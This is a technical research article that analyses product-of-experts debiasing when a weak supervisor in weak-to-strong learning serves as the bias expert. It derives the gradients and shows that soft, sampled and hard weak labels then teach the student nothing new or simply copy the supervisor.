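# Using the weak supervisor as the bias expert in product-of-experts training

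## Product-of-experts training and learning from a weak supervisor

Product-of-experts training is a method for keeping a classifier from relying on a misleading cue in its training data. Researchers first train a model that sees only the cue, the bias expert, and then train the main model on whatever the bias expert cannot predict. In weak-to-strong learning, a separate line of research, a capable pretrained model (the strong student) learns from labels produced by a less capable model or a person (the weak supervisor). Some of those labels are wrong, and many of the errors follow a pattern. If the weak supervisor is a model, it will reproduce the pattern on any input, so it looks like a ready-made bias expert, though whether it can serve as one depends on the details of the two methods.

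### Language inference and its cues

Much of the work on the product method concerns natural language inference, in which a classifier receives a premise and a hypothesis and assigns one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it cannot be true, and neutral if it might be true. One dataset's guidelines for annotators use the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". For this premise, "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral.

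Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the large datasets, and they took shortcuts. A quick way to contradict a sentence is to put "not" or "nobody" into it, so negation words became a sign of contradiction. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67% of the pairs in SNLI, a Stanford dataset built on image captions, and about 53% in its successor, MultiNLI. Always guessing the most common label gets roughly 35%.

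*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) gives the example of the premise "Kids work at computers with a teacher's help" and the hypothesis "There is no teacher in the room". The correct label is contradiction, but a model can predict it from the word "no" without reading the premise. The cue is spurious because it correlates with the label in this data without being the reason for it. Such artifacts "do not render any particular example incorrect", as Gururangan and colleagues put it; the problem is the mix of examples. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), only 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs in one MultiNLI training set, fewer than 1%, combine a common negation word with the label entailment. A model that treats negation as contradiction therefore incurs almost no penalty.

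MultiNLI (MNLI), one of two datasets that recur in this literature, is the general test of the task. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) collected its 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) explains that MNLI's "matched" test set draws on the genres in the training data and its "mismatched" set on other genres. But crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both test sets in the same way as for the training data, and the hypothesis-only classifier does nearly as well on the mismatched set (52.3%) as on the matched one (53.9%), so one cannot tell from a high MNLI score whether a model reads the premise.

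McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test directly for a family of shortcuts based on word overlap. A model might assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words, any unbroken run of its words, or any complete phrase or clause inside it. It would then wrongly conclude that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". For each of these three shortcuts, HANS has 10,000 pairs generated from templates and labelled either entailment or non-entailment. The shortcut gives the right label for half of the pairs and the wrong label for the other half. McCoy and colleagues tested four models that did well on MNLI, including the pretrained language model BERT. All four were almost always right where the shortcut works, but where it fails their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared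 with 50% for random guessing. A good part of this comes from the MNLI training data, in which they counted 2,158 pairs that support the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it.

### Training against a bias expert

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe the two-stage version of the remedy. They first train the bias expert on the ordinary training labels but restrict its input to the cue. For MNLI artifacts, the input could be the hypothesis without the premise; for HANS, they used features of the words that the two sentences share. They then freeze the bias expert for the second stage.

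In the second stage the main model sees the whole input. Write *p* for its probabilities over the classes and *b* for the bias expert's. Training does not score *p* against the label. It scores the combination

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b),$$

which amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each class and rescaling the results to sum to one. The name "product of experts" comes from Geoffrey Hinton's work of 2002 on combining models this way. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the combination gives to the label, and only the main model's parameters move. After training, the researchers discard the bias expert and use the main model alone. (Multiplying is the correct way to combine the two only if the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label, and if the classes are equally common.)

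As an invented example, suppose the bias expert is given "There is no teacher in the room" and assigns 0.90 to contradiction, the correct label, and 0.05 to each of the other two. The main model is untrained and assigns each label one third. In ordinary training, the push on the main model's score for the correct label is one minus the probability it assigns that label, here 0.67. With the product, the combined probability of contradiction is already 0.90, so the push is discounted to 0.10. Now take "A man is asleep" and "The man is not awake", a pair labelled entailment, where the negation misleads. If the bias expert again assigns 0.90 to contradiction, the combined probability of entailment is only 0.05, and the push rises to 0.95. The two pairs count equally in ordinary training, but with the product the second counts more than nine times as much as the first, and it is the pair from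 which the model can learn to use the premise.

The method works on problems of this kind. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, who train both models at once instead of in two stages, tried it on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence from Wikipedia. Their bias expert received only the claim. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.3% on a test set that other researchers had balanced so that the claim alone doesn't help predict the answer, and stayed at about 86% on the ordinary development set. Clark and colleagues found gains on all five of their out-of-domain tests, although some came from variants of the formula. Both teams had to know the cue beforehand to decide what input to give the bias expert.

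Researchers still use the name "product of experts", though not always the formula. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, April 2026) reports results on SNLI with a small pretrained model. Accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. However, the paper uses the ordinary loss with a weight on each example, not a product. The weight shrinks as the bias model's top probability grows, whichever class that probability is on. For the "not awake" pair above, where the bias model is confident and wrong, the product raises the example's influence, while Mathew's weighting lowers it. The paper also gives two different accuracies for its hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.8%, so its results are weak evidence about the product formula.

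### Learning from a weak supervisor

Weak-to-strong learning addresses a worry about future AI systems. People currently train language models partly by judging their outputs, which may at some point become too complicated for people to judge reliably. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying this problem now by using a small model in place of the human judge. On their language tasks, they split each dataset in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the true labels of the first half to produce the weak supervisor. Its predictions on the second half serve as weak labels. They then fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the second half with those weak labels. They also train the large model on true labels to get a ceiling for the student's performance.

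A student that merely copied its supervisor would end up exactly as accurate as the supervisor. The hope is that the large model has already picked up most of what the task requires in pretraining, and that the weak labels need only point out which task it is. Students in these experiments did usually beat their supervisors, though they often fell well short of the ceiling. To express how far a student gets, Burns and colleagues define the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

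$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well with weak labels as with true ones. In one of their smaller experiments, on image classification, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old network with 56.6% accuracy. A student using features from a stronger vision model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true labels, so its PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or about 41.5%. Because PGR measures the share of this gap that the student recovers, a less accurate student can have a higher PGR. With features from a less powerful vision model, the student reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with true labels, but its PGR was 57.8%.

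Wen, Qiu and colleagues later used the same measure in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* to score AI agents that search for better training methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the same study, reports that on a dataset of chat preferences, the best method that two human researchers tuned scored 0.23 and the agents' best method scored 0.97.

Weak labels can be soft or hard. A soft label is the supervisor's whole probability distribution, such as 0.8 for "correct" and 0.2 for "incorrect". A hard label is only the top class, in this case "correct". Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their language tasks and hard labels for chess puzzles, keeping only the move that the supervisor rated most likely. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) write in *Residual-as-Teacher* that soft labels have generally worked better in the older practice of training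 one model to imitate another.

A supervisor's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen class. The supervisor is calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies. For example, about nine hundred of a thousand labels with confidence 0.9 would be correct. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated. But calibration is an average over all the labels at a given confidence, so it does not show which examples the supervisor gets wrong. The hundred wrong labels could be scattered at random, or they could all be in one kind of example, such as sentences with a double negative, where the supervisor would be confident and nearly always wrong.

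Clustered mistakes are the main concern because a student can learn the pattern behind them. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure as a strong model becoming confidently wrong in its weak teacher's blind spots.

### The supervisor as bias expert

Burns and colleagues relate their setting to debiasing, because weak labels carry a bias that comes from the supervisor's lack of ability. They call it a "particularly difficult debiasing problem where the bias is unknown". The usual method is to train a cue-only model, such as a hypothesis-only model, but this requires knowing the cue in advance, and the causes of a weak supervisor's mistakes are unknown.

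The proposal is to use the weak supervisor as the bias expert, without naming a specific cue. The supervisor's class probabilities become *b* in the formula, and the student's become *p*. The weak labels remain the training target, and the student is used alone after training. The supervisor by definition has all of its own systematic errors, including those no researcher has noticed. It needs no extra training, and if the weak labels are soft, the values of *b* are already saved. The aim also seems right, because a student that gets little credit for predicting what the supervisor predicts should be less likely to copy its mistakes.

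However, the proposal is odd in that the same model supplies both the labels and the bias expert's predictions. In language inference, these come from different sources. People supplied the labels, which are mostly right, and the expert crudely predicts them from a fragment of the input.

As of December 2026, no published work seems to have proposed or tested this use of a weak supervisor. The closest published method is the "product confidence loss", which Burns and colleagues tried in an appendix. It also multiplies the supervisor's probabilities by the student's, but it uses the product as the target for the student to match, whereas product-of-experts training uses it as the prediction. This reverses the effect of the supervisor's confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a student gives the supervisor's chosen class 0.7 in a two-class task. As the supervisor's confidence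 rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the product target moves from 0.7 to almost 1, and the pull on the student toward that class grows from zero to 0.30. With the product as the prediction and a hard label as the target, the pull shrinks over the same range from 0.30 to less than 0.01. In preliminary experiments, the product confidence loss beat plain training on two language tasks but did much worse than the team's main method, which rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. Those results are little evidence of how well the proposal would work.

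Most other work on weak-to-strong training also takes the opposite approach to product-of-experts training. Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods that their agents found. None uses the weak teacher as a bias expert, and some rely more heavily on its confident labels. One of them trains first on the most confident half of the data, then on the rest. The research group EleutherAI tried several modified loss functions with open models on 21 datasets and got generally negative results. The one possible exception was a loss that also rewards confidence.

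Yamamoto and Wainwright's work is the closest in aim, since it also tries to stop a student from inheriting its teacher's bias. They repeatedly refit the teacher to the student's errors on examples with known answers, and use its error estimates to correct the student on new inputs. The teacher never provides labels for the student to imitate. Unlike the proposal, their method needs true labels during the student's training.

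## Checking whether the supervisor meets the conditions for a bias expert

Two of the teams that proposed this kind of training in 2019 described the conditions under which it should work. A weak supervisor fails most of them, mainly because it made the labels, not because of its accuracy.

### Why multiplying can separate a cue from the rest

Clark and colleagues split an input *x* into the cue, $x^{b}$, and a view of everything else, $x^{-b}$. They assume that the two are independent given the label *c*. Among contradictions, for example, the presence of "not" in the hypothesis should tell you nothing about the rest of the pair. The product then follows in five lines:

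$$
\begin{aligned}
p(c\mid x) &= p(c\mid x^{b},x^{-b})\\
&\propto p(c\mid x^{-b})\;p(x^{b}\mid c,x^{-b})\\
&= p(c\mid x^{-b})\;p(x^{b}\mid c)\\
&= p(c\mid x^{-b})\;\frac{p(c\mid x^{b})\,p(x^{b})}{p(c)}\\
&\propto p(c\mid x^{-b})\;\frac{p(c\mid x^{b})}{p(c)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line splits the input. The second is Bayes' rule with $x^{-b}$ held fixed. The third assumes that the cue is independent of the rest of the input given the label, so $x^{-b}$ drops out of the second factor. The fourth applies Bayes' rule again to turn the probability of the cue given the label into the probability of the label given the cue, which a classifier can estimate. The last line drops $p(x^{b})$, which is the same for every class.

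The bias expert estimates $p(c\mid x^{b})$, and the main model is meant to learn $p(c\mid x^{-b})$. Training the main model on $x^{-b}$ directly would be simpler, but it usually isn't possible to construct that view. For example, removing the negation words from a sentence changes its meaning. Clark and colleagues leave out the division by $p(c)$, and on MNLI they do so because its three classes are equally common.

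An invented example with two equally common classes shows what the main model learns. Suppose the cue favours contradiction by 0.8 to 0.2, while the rest of the input favours entailment by 0.6 to 0.4. The products are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for contradiction and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for entailment, so about 73% of such pairs are contradictions. An ordinary model would learn to predict this 73%. If the expert supplies the 0.8, the main model has to favour entailment by 0.6 to 0.4 to bring the combined prediction to 73%. This works because the labels depend on something besides the cue, which makes the proportion of contradictions 73% rather than 80%.

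Clark and colleagues also tested a case in which independence fails. They put an artificial token in front of MNLI hypotheses and gave the expert only that token. The token matched the label 90% of the time in 80% of the training examples and was random in the rest. A second token, which the expert did not receive, showed which of these two groups an example belonged to. On test data with random tokens, product-of-experts training reached 71.9% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for ordinary training and 78.9% for a model trained without the bias. The main model had learned to cancel the expert's prediction wherever the second token marked it as unreliable. On those examples, it assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the class indicated by the first token, while an unbiased model would have assigned one third.

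### What makes a cue a bias

Nothing in the derivation requires the cue to be misleading. For He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, a feature is a bias if its relation to the label changes between training and testing. They write *b(x)* for the biased features and *g(x)* for the others, *p* for the training distribution and *q* for the test distribution. The biased features can be equally common in both, and *g(x)* keeps its relation to the label, but

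$$p(y\mid b(x)) \neq q(y\mid b(x)).$$

Crowd workers' shortcuts created the link between negation and contradiction, and the eventual users of a system have no reason to take those shortcuts. A model that relies on the link will decide that "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love cats". Clark and colleagues similarly ask for features that correlate with the label in training and are known to be uncorrelated or anticorrelated with it at test time. In one of their datasets of questions about pictures, "2" is a common answer to "How many" questions in the training set but a rare one in the test set.

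Researchers usually don't have the test data when they train the expert, so they can't measure the change. He et al. instead give the expert insufficient input, such as the hypothesis alone. Nobody can tell from a hypothesis whether an unseen premise entails it, so a classifier that does well anyway is probably exploiting a bias, though they admit that insufficient input may still include useful information. HANS, a test set built to break word-overlap shortcuts, allows a check afterwards. One of their experts, which used handmade features, mostly of word overlap, got 65.4% on MNLI, far better than guessing, but recognised no non-entailments on HANS.

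### A label that repeats the expert

In language inference, a label contains information that the cue lacks. In an SNLI example from Gururangan and colleagues, the premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" and the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The "not" hints at the answer, but the sentence is a contradiction only because the woman in the premise is selling, so someone who has read only the hypothesis can still learn something from the label.

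A weak supervisor reads the whole input, and its class probabilities determine its hard label. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, stress that no outside noise process corrupts such labels; some inputs get the wrong label every time. Their example supervisor is a rule that marks a review as positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible".

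Suppose the rule marks the review "Incredible that anyone paid to see this" as positive. If the rule is also the bias expert, its prediction always matches the training label, because the rule produced both. A human would have marked this review as negative, and the product would have given that label extra influence because the expert got it wrong.

The same thing happens in Clark and colleagues' derivation if the supervisor's output takes the place of the cue. The output fixes the hard label, so $p(c\mid x)$ and $p(c\mid x^{b})$ are both 1 for that label and 0 for every other class. The last line then holds for any values of $p(c\mid x^{-b})$ at all, provided that the label's own value isn't zero. In the earlier example, the gap between 73% and 80% determined the main model's factor. Here there is no gap, and the data cannot identify the factor. (With soft labels, or labels drawn at random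 from the supervisor's probabilities, the expert matches the labels' distribution exactly and the leftover factor is flat.)

In practice the supervisor might give its chosen class a probability of 0.8, not 1, so training on hard labels doesn't stop completely. But the remaining signal comes from rounding 0.8 up to 1, which adds no information about the true label.

Rounding the supervisor's predictions to hard labels also leaves it miscalibrated as a bias expert. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, prove that debiasing gets worse as the expert's calibration error grows beyond a threshold. The expert estimates how likely each training label is given the cue, so it needs to be calibrated against the training labels. Weak supervisors are typically well calibrated against the truth, but the training labels here are the supervisor's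 own hard labels, which it matches 100% of the time, even where its confidence is only 0.8. Recalibrating it against those labels would push every confidence to 1 and the training signal to zero.

The input is still useful. Lang and colleagues discuss an assumption from earlier work that, given the weak label, the input contains no further information about the truth. They point out that if this were so, training a student would produce no gain. The assumption is usually false, because a strong model may well detect the sarcasm in the review. But it does so from the input and its pretraining, and the weak label adds no information beyond the supervisor's output.

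### Why more weak labels don't help

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains why, for tasks with numerical labels, patterns in the weak labels cannot by themselves reveal the supervisor's errors. Adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from the supervisor's error leaves every weak label unchanged. The paper constructs two situations with identical inputs, weak labels and trained students. In one, a student's squared error is higher than its supervisor's by 1, and in the other it is lower by 3. No method can determine from the weak labels which situation holds, even with unlimited data, but correct labels on some of the inputs can distinguish the two.

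For classification, *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) measures how much signal the noisy labels contain at each input. The signal is zero wherever the most likely noisy label differs from the most likely true one, which for a deterministic supervisor means every input it gets wrong. Suppose such inputs make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data and there are *K* classes. Then any learner that uses only noisy labels will, on some problems, have an expected error at least $\frac{K-1}{K}\varepsilon$ above the best possible. For a yes/no task and a supervisor that is wrong 20% of the time, that is 10 percentage points. Given enough data, training as if the noisy labels were correct is guaranteed to come within about 20 points of the best possible error, so a more sophisticated loss has little room to improve on it in the worst case.

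Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, likewise conclude that learning from noisy labels is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions. They reach this conclusion even though they exclude inputs that always get the wrong label, and all of a deterministic supervisor's mistakes are of this kind.

These are worst-case results, and real students often beat their supervisors, so some helpful assumption must hold in those cases. Lang and colleagues propose that wrongly labelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours, and that the student tends to treat neighbours alike. The student then can't copy the supervisor's mistakes without getting many of the neighbours wrong too. The choice of student matters a great deal. On the "incredible"/"horrible" labels, a student that only counts words can fit the rule perfectly by putting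 all its weight on those two words, while a simple classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model did better than the rule. Multiplying by the supervisor's probabilities doesn't provide a suitable student or suitable data, and the improvement depends on both.

Independence would be another sufficient assumption, if it held. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) considers a labeller that uses one set of features, with a second set that is independent of the first given the true label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the labeller is right 80% of the time in both classes and marks 68% of the inputs with a certain second-set feature as positive. The paper's formula gives the true share of positives among them:

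$$\frac{0.68 + 0.8 - 1}{0.8 + 0.8 - 1} = 0.8.$$

The correction works because the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the second set of features. A weak supervisor that reads the whole input leaves no such set. If it mislabels inputs with double negatives, for example, its mistakes depend on a feature that the student also uses. Difficulty also links the two models, since an input with clear evidence for the student is likely to get a confident answer from the supervisor too.

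### Most of what the supervisor predicts is true

He and colleagues' definition also requires a test distribution where the cue's relation to the label changes. HANS provides one for word overlap, but in weak-to-strong learning the student's inputs are normally of the same kind during and after training, and the supervisor would be about as accurate on both.

If a supervisor is right on 80% of the inputs in a balanced yes/no task, a perfect student would agree with it 80% of the time. If training instead made the student's answers unrelated to the supervisor's, as one would want if the supervisor were a cue unrelated to the correct answer, the two would agree on about half of the inputs. When they disagree, the student is right only if the supervisor is wrong, which happens on at most 20% of all inputs. The student would therefore be wrong on at least about 30% of all inputs, compared with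 20% for the supervisor. Researchers could build a test set on which the supervisor is right only half the time, but they would need trusted labels to do it, and the results would be a poor guide to performance on ordinary inputs.

The aim is to reduce the student's agreement with the supervisor where the supervisor is wrong and keep it everywhere else. Burns and colleagues found that plainly trained students agreed with their supervisors too much. The agreement rate was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which shows that the students copied some of the errors. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used lowered agreement mainly where the supervisor was wrong.

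A supervisor may still contain a bias in He and colleagues' sense. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) use the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. In their theory, a student with enough weak labels always beats its teacher if unusual backgrounds are equally common in both models' training data, but may fail to beat it otherwise. They describe a weak teacher's labels as "a different source of bias" from the one that standard methods address. An expert that received only the background could meet the conditions for a bias expert, but the teacher could not, because its output also depends on the animal.

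### The role of correct labels

A model that sees the whole input can still serve as a bias expert. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (2020), Sanh, Wolf and colleagues used a small language model that reads both sentences, without specifying any bias cue, and still made the main model less dependent on word overlap. The small model closely resembles a weak supervisor, but it did not produce the labels. Both models trained on MNLI's human labels, and the method depends on them: "To recognize errors from the weak learner, we use the gold labels". Gold labels are the dataset's reference labels, which researchers treat as correct, and the weak-supervisor proposal lacks them.

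Sanh and colleagues group training examples by how confident the small model is and whether it is right. The examples it gets confidently wrong are crucial because they push the main model away from the shortcut, and the team checked that MNLI contains some. When a weak supervisor provides the hard training labels and also serves as the bias expert, there are no such examples, because its predictions always match the labels. If the supervisor makes a confident mistake, the label contains the same mistake, so the example looks like one the expert got right and product-of-experts training gives it less weight.

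He and colleagues describe a similar worst case for their method, in which an added feature reveals the label of every training example. An expert that uses this feature to predict every label perfectly leaves the main model with zero gradient. They conclude that "we need more information to correct the bias", for instance from additional data. A supervisor that serves as the expert for its own labels has this problem from the start, because it produced the labels it is predicting.

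| | Cue-only expert (He and colleagues) | Small-model expert (Sanh and colleagues) | Weak supervisor as expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the labels | Crowd workers | Crowd workers | The supervisor |
| What the expert sees | Part of the input, such as the hypothesis | The whole input | The whole input |
| What a disagreement between expert and label means | The cue points to the wrong answer | The small model has probably made a mistake | Never occurs with hard labels; pure chance if the labels are random draws from the supervisor's probabilities |
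| What is left after removing the expert | What the rest of the input shows about the label | What the small model failed to learn | No information about the truth beyond the supervisor's own output |

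## What the student learns from soft, sampled and hard weak labels

A label that repeats the supervisor's output contains no new information about the truth, but training on it still changes the student in a way that depends on the label's form. With soft labels, the student learns to give every class the same probability. The same happens on average with sampled labels, each of which is a class drawn at random from the supervisor's distribution. With hard labels, the student learns to copy the supervisor.

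The results for soft, sampled and hard labels all follow from one gradient. Published analyses of the product method assume that the expert does not supply the labels. The calculations below that use the supervisor as both labeler and expert are therefore new, and their numbers are invented.

### The gradient of the product loss

For one training example, write $w_k$ for the supervisor's probability of class *k*, $p_k$ for the student's, and $t_k$ for the target's. The student computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, $z_k$, with $p_k$ proportional to $e^{z_k}$. The product of the two models is

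$$q_k = \frac{w_k\,p_k}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j} = \frac{w_k\,e^{z_k}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{z_j}},$$

and the loss is the cross-entropy between the target and this product:

$$L = -\sum_k t_k \log q_k = -\sum_k t_k\,(\log w_k + z_k) + \log \sum_j w_j\,e^{z_j}.$$

The supervisor doesn't change during training, so $\log w_k$ is a constant. Differentiating with respect to $z_k$, the first sum contributes $-t_k$ and the last term contributes $q_k$, which leaves

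$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = q_k - t_k.$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a class's score rises when the product gives it less probability than the target does and falls when the product gives it more. In ordinary training the gradient is $p_k - t_k$, and the product method only replaces *p* with *q*. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues derive the same difference for a single correct label. They also note that an expert that gives every class equal probability brings back ordinary training, because *q* then equals *p*.

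He and colleagues write the loss in another way that helps here. Up to a constant, it is ordinary cross-entropy plus one extra term:

$$L = -\sum_k t_k \log p_k + \log \sum_k w_k\,p_k.$$

The extra term is smallest when the student puts its probability on the classes the expert rates least likely. If the expert also made the labels, the first term pulls the student toward the supervisor's predictions and the extra term pushes it away from them. Which effect is stronger depends on the kind of label.

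### Where training ends with a separate expert

Xiong and colleagues give the student's best possible prediction for any bias expert *b*:

$$p^*(c\mid x) \propto \frac{P(c\mid x)}{b(c\mid x)}.$$

Here $P(c\mid x)$ is the distribution of the training labels for input *x*. The loss is lowest when the product matches that distribution, so the student has to learn the factor missing from the expert's prediction. In the earlier example, 73% of the pairs are contradictions, and the probability of contradiction based on the cue alone is 80%. Dividing the label distribution by the cue-based one and rescaling again gives the student a probability of 0.6 for entailment.

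The student in this example predicts entailment for pairs that are mostly contradictions. Xiong and colleagues' second theorem describes exactly when this happens, for two equally common classes. Call the more likely training label for an input its best in-distribution prediction. The trained student departs from it if and only if

$$b(\text{best class}\mid x) > P(\text{best class}\mid x).$$

The student predicts class 0 when $P_0/b_0 > P_1/b_1$. Since each pair of probabilities sums to one, this simplifies to $P_0 > b_0$. In the example, 0.80 is more than 0.73, so the student switches.

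Researchers accept this drop in accuracy when the cue is real, because they expect the cue to mislead on other data. The size of the drop depends on the expert's confidence. Xiong and colleagues report that, with an overconfident expert that used word-overlap features, the product loss gave 82.8% accuracy on ordinary MNLI data, compared with 84.2% for plain training. Recalibrating the expert raised accuracy to 83.9% or 84.1%, depending on the calibration method. Their hypothesis-only expert was underconfident, and recalibrating it lowered accuracy slightly, from 83.2% to 82.9% or 82.7%. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs, but both are in the direction the theorem predicts.

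### Soft labels teach nothing

Now let the supervisor fill both roles. With soft labels the target distribution is *w* and the expert is also *w*, so Xiong and colleagues' formula becomes

$$p^*(c\mid x) \propto \frac{w(c\mid x)}{w(c\mid x)} = 1.$$

The best student gives every class the same probability on every input. The gradient $q_k - w_k$ is zero for every class only with this student, because multiplying by any other student's probabilities would change the supervisor's.

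Suppose that in a two-class task the supervisor gives the true class 0.3 and the student, thanks to its pretraining, gives it 0.8. Ordinary training has a gradient of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 on the true class's logit and pulls the student down to 0.3, where it has adopted the supervisor's mistake. With the product loss, the combined probability of the true class is

$$q = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63,$$

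so the gradient is about 0.33. The student still moves down, but it stops at 0.5. It hasn't learned the supervisor's error, and it no longer knows the answer either.

In a two-class task with soft labels, the product loss lowers the student's confidence even when the student agrees with the supervisor. If the supervisor gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.95, ordinary training lowers the student's probability to 0.9, while the product loss lowers it to 0.5. The product loss has this effect on every example, whichever class the student prefers and whether or not the supervisor is right.

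The effect of this training depends on where the student starts. A pretrained model with a freshly initialised output layer begins close to uniform, so its gradients are close to zero from the first step and the loss hardly moves, which might look like a bug. If the student instead starts from the answers it gives to a prompt, training flattens their probabilities. Its accuracy may hold for a while, since a probability falling from 0.8 toward 0.5 still favours the same class. But near the end the gap between the classes is tiny, and small fitting errors can change which class the student predicts.

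The second theorem shows that this end point is sensitive to small mismatches between the labels and the expert. With $b = w$ the two sides of the theorem's condition are equal on every input, so even a small mismatch determines which class the student favours. If the soft labels give a class 0.70 but the copy of the supervisor used as the expert gives it 0.75, perhaps because someone changed a setting between the two runs, the best student gives that class about 0.44. A supervisor that is consistently a little more confident as an expert than as a labeller would produce a student that contradicts it on every input, including those the supervisor gets right.

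### Sampled labels add noise

A sampled label is a single class drawn from the supervisor's distribution, so over many draws the classes appear in the proportions that the distribution gives. Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, compare soft and sampled labels for ordinary training, where the soft labels are the exact probabilities behind the draws. They assume that the student can represent those probabilities and that none of them is close to zero. Under these assumptions, both kinds of label have the same optimum. At that optimum, the gradient is zero on every example with soft labels, but only on average with sampled labels.

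When the supervisor samples its labels from *w*, those exact probabilities are *w* itself, and the same argument applies to the product loss with *q* in place of *p*. The optimum is again $q = w$, which means a uniform student. In the running example, the sampled label is the true class 30% of the time and pushes that class's logit up by 0.37. The other 70% of the time, it pushes the logit down by 0.63. The average is a downward push of 0.33, as with soft labels. Once the student's probability for the true class reaches 0.5, the pushes are 0.7 up and 0.3 down, which cancel on average, although individual labels still move the logit.

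This assumes a fresh draw each time the student sees an example. If researchers draw each label once and store it, a large student can memorise the draws. Morad and colleagues warn that with a finite set of single-class labels, the model with the lowest training loss is often overfitted. Stored draws therefore behave like hard labels of lower quality. If a calibrated supervisor has confidence 0.9 in a two-class task, its top class is right 90% of the time, but a draw from its distribution is right only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

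### Hard labels teach the supervisor's answer

With hard labels, the target puts all its probability on the supervisor's chosen class, *c*. Xiong and colleagues' formula divides 1 by $w_c$ for that class and 0 by a positive number for every other class. After rescaling, the best student gives *c* a probability of 1, so the expert's probabilities don't affect the result. Their second theorem leads to the same conclusion for two classes, because the student would depart from the supervisor's label only if $w_c$ were greater than 1, which is impossible.

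The gradient on the chosen class's logit is $q_c - 1$, so training pushes that logit up by $1 - q_c$ and pushes the other classes' logits down. The push on the chosen class is positive as long as the supervisor assigns some probability to another class, whether or not the label is right and however confident the student is in a different answer.

The extra term in He et al. opposes cross-entropy's push toward the supervisor's chosen class, but is too weak to cancel it. If the supervisor has confidence 0.7 and the student is undecided between two classes, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the chosen class up by 0.5 and the extra term pushes it down by 0.2, for a net push of 0.3. In general, the net push for an undecided student is one minus the supervisor's confidence, so it is 0.1 at confidence 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99, compared with 0.5 in ordinary training in each case.

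Sanh and colleagues analyse the two-class case using log-odds, the logarithm of one class's probability divided by the other's. The product's log-odds are the sum of the supervisor's and the student's, so a supervisor that is confident in its label already shifts the product toward that label. This reduces how much the student is trained but doesn't change the direction of that training.

The following table uses the earlier example, where the supervisor gives the true class a probability of 0.3 and the student starts at 0.8. The first push is on the true class's logit, and a minus sign means the student becomes less sure of that class. The end point is the student's final probability for the true class.

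| Weak label | Ordinary training: first push | Ordinary training: end point | Product loss: first push | Product loss: end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | −0.50 | 0.3 | −0.33 | 0.5 |
| Sampled afresh each time (average) | −0.50 | 0.3 | −0.33 | 0.5 |
| Hard | −0.80 | 0 | −0.63 | 0 |

Every push in the table is negative. With a trusted label, the product loss would push the true class up by 0.37 instead.

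The head start can greatly affect how long the copying takes. Suppose each example's logits moved independently in small, equal steps, and the student began at 0.8 for the true class. If the supervisor were 70% confident in the wrong class, training with the product loss would take about 1.5 times as many steps as ordinary training to bring the student down to 0.5. It would take 3.8 times as many at 90% confidence and about 35 times as many at 99%. The delay is just as long when the supervisor is right and the student is wrong.

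### Why the discount fades late in training

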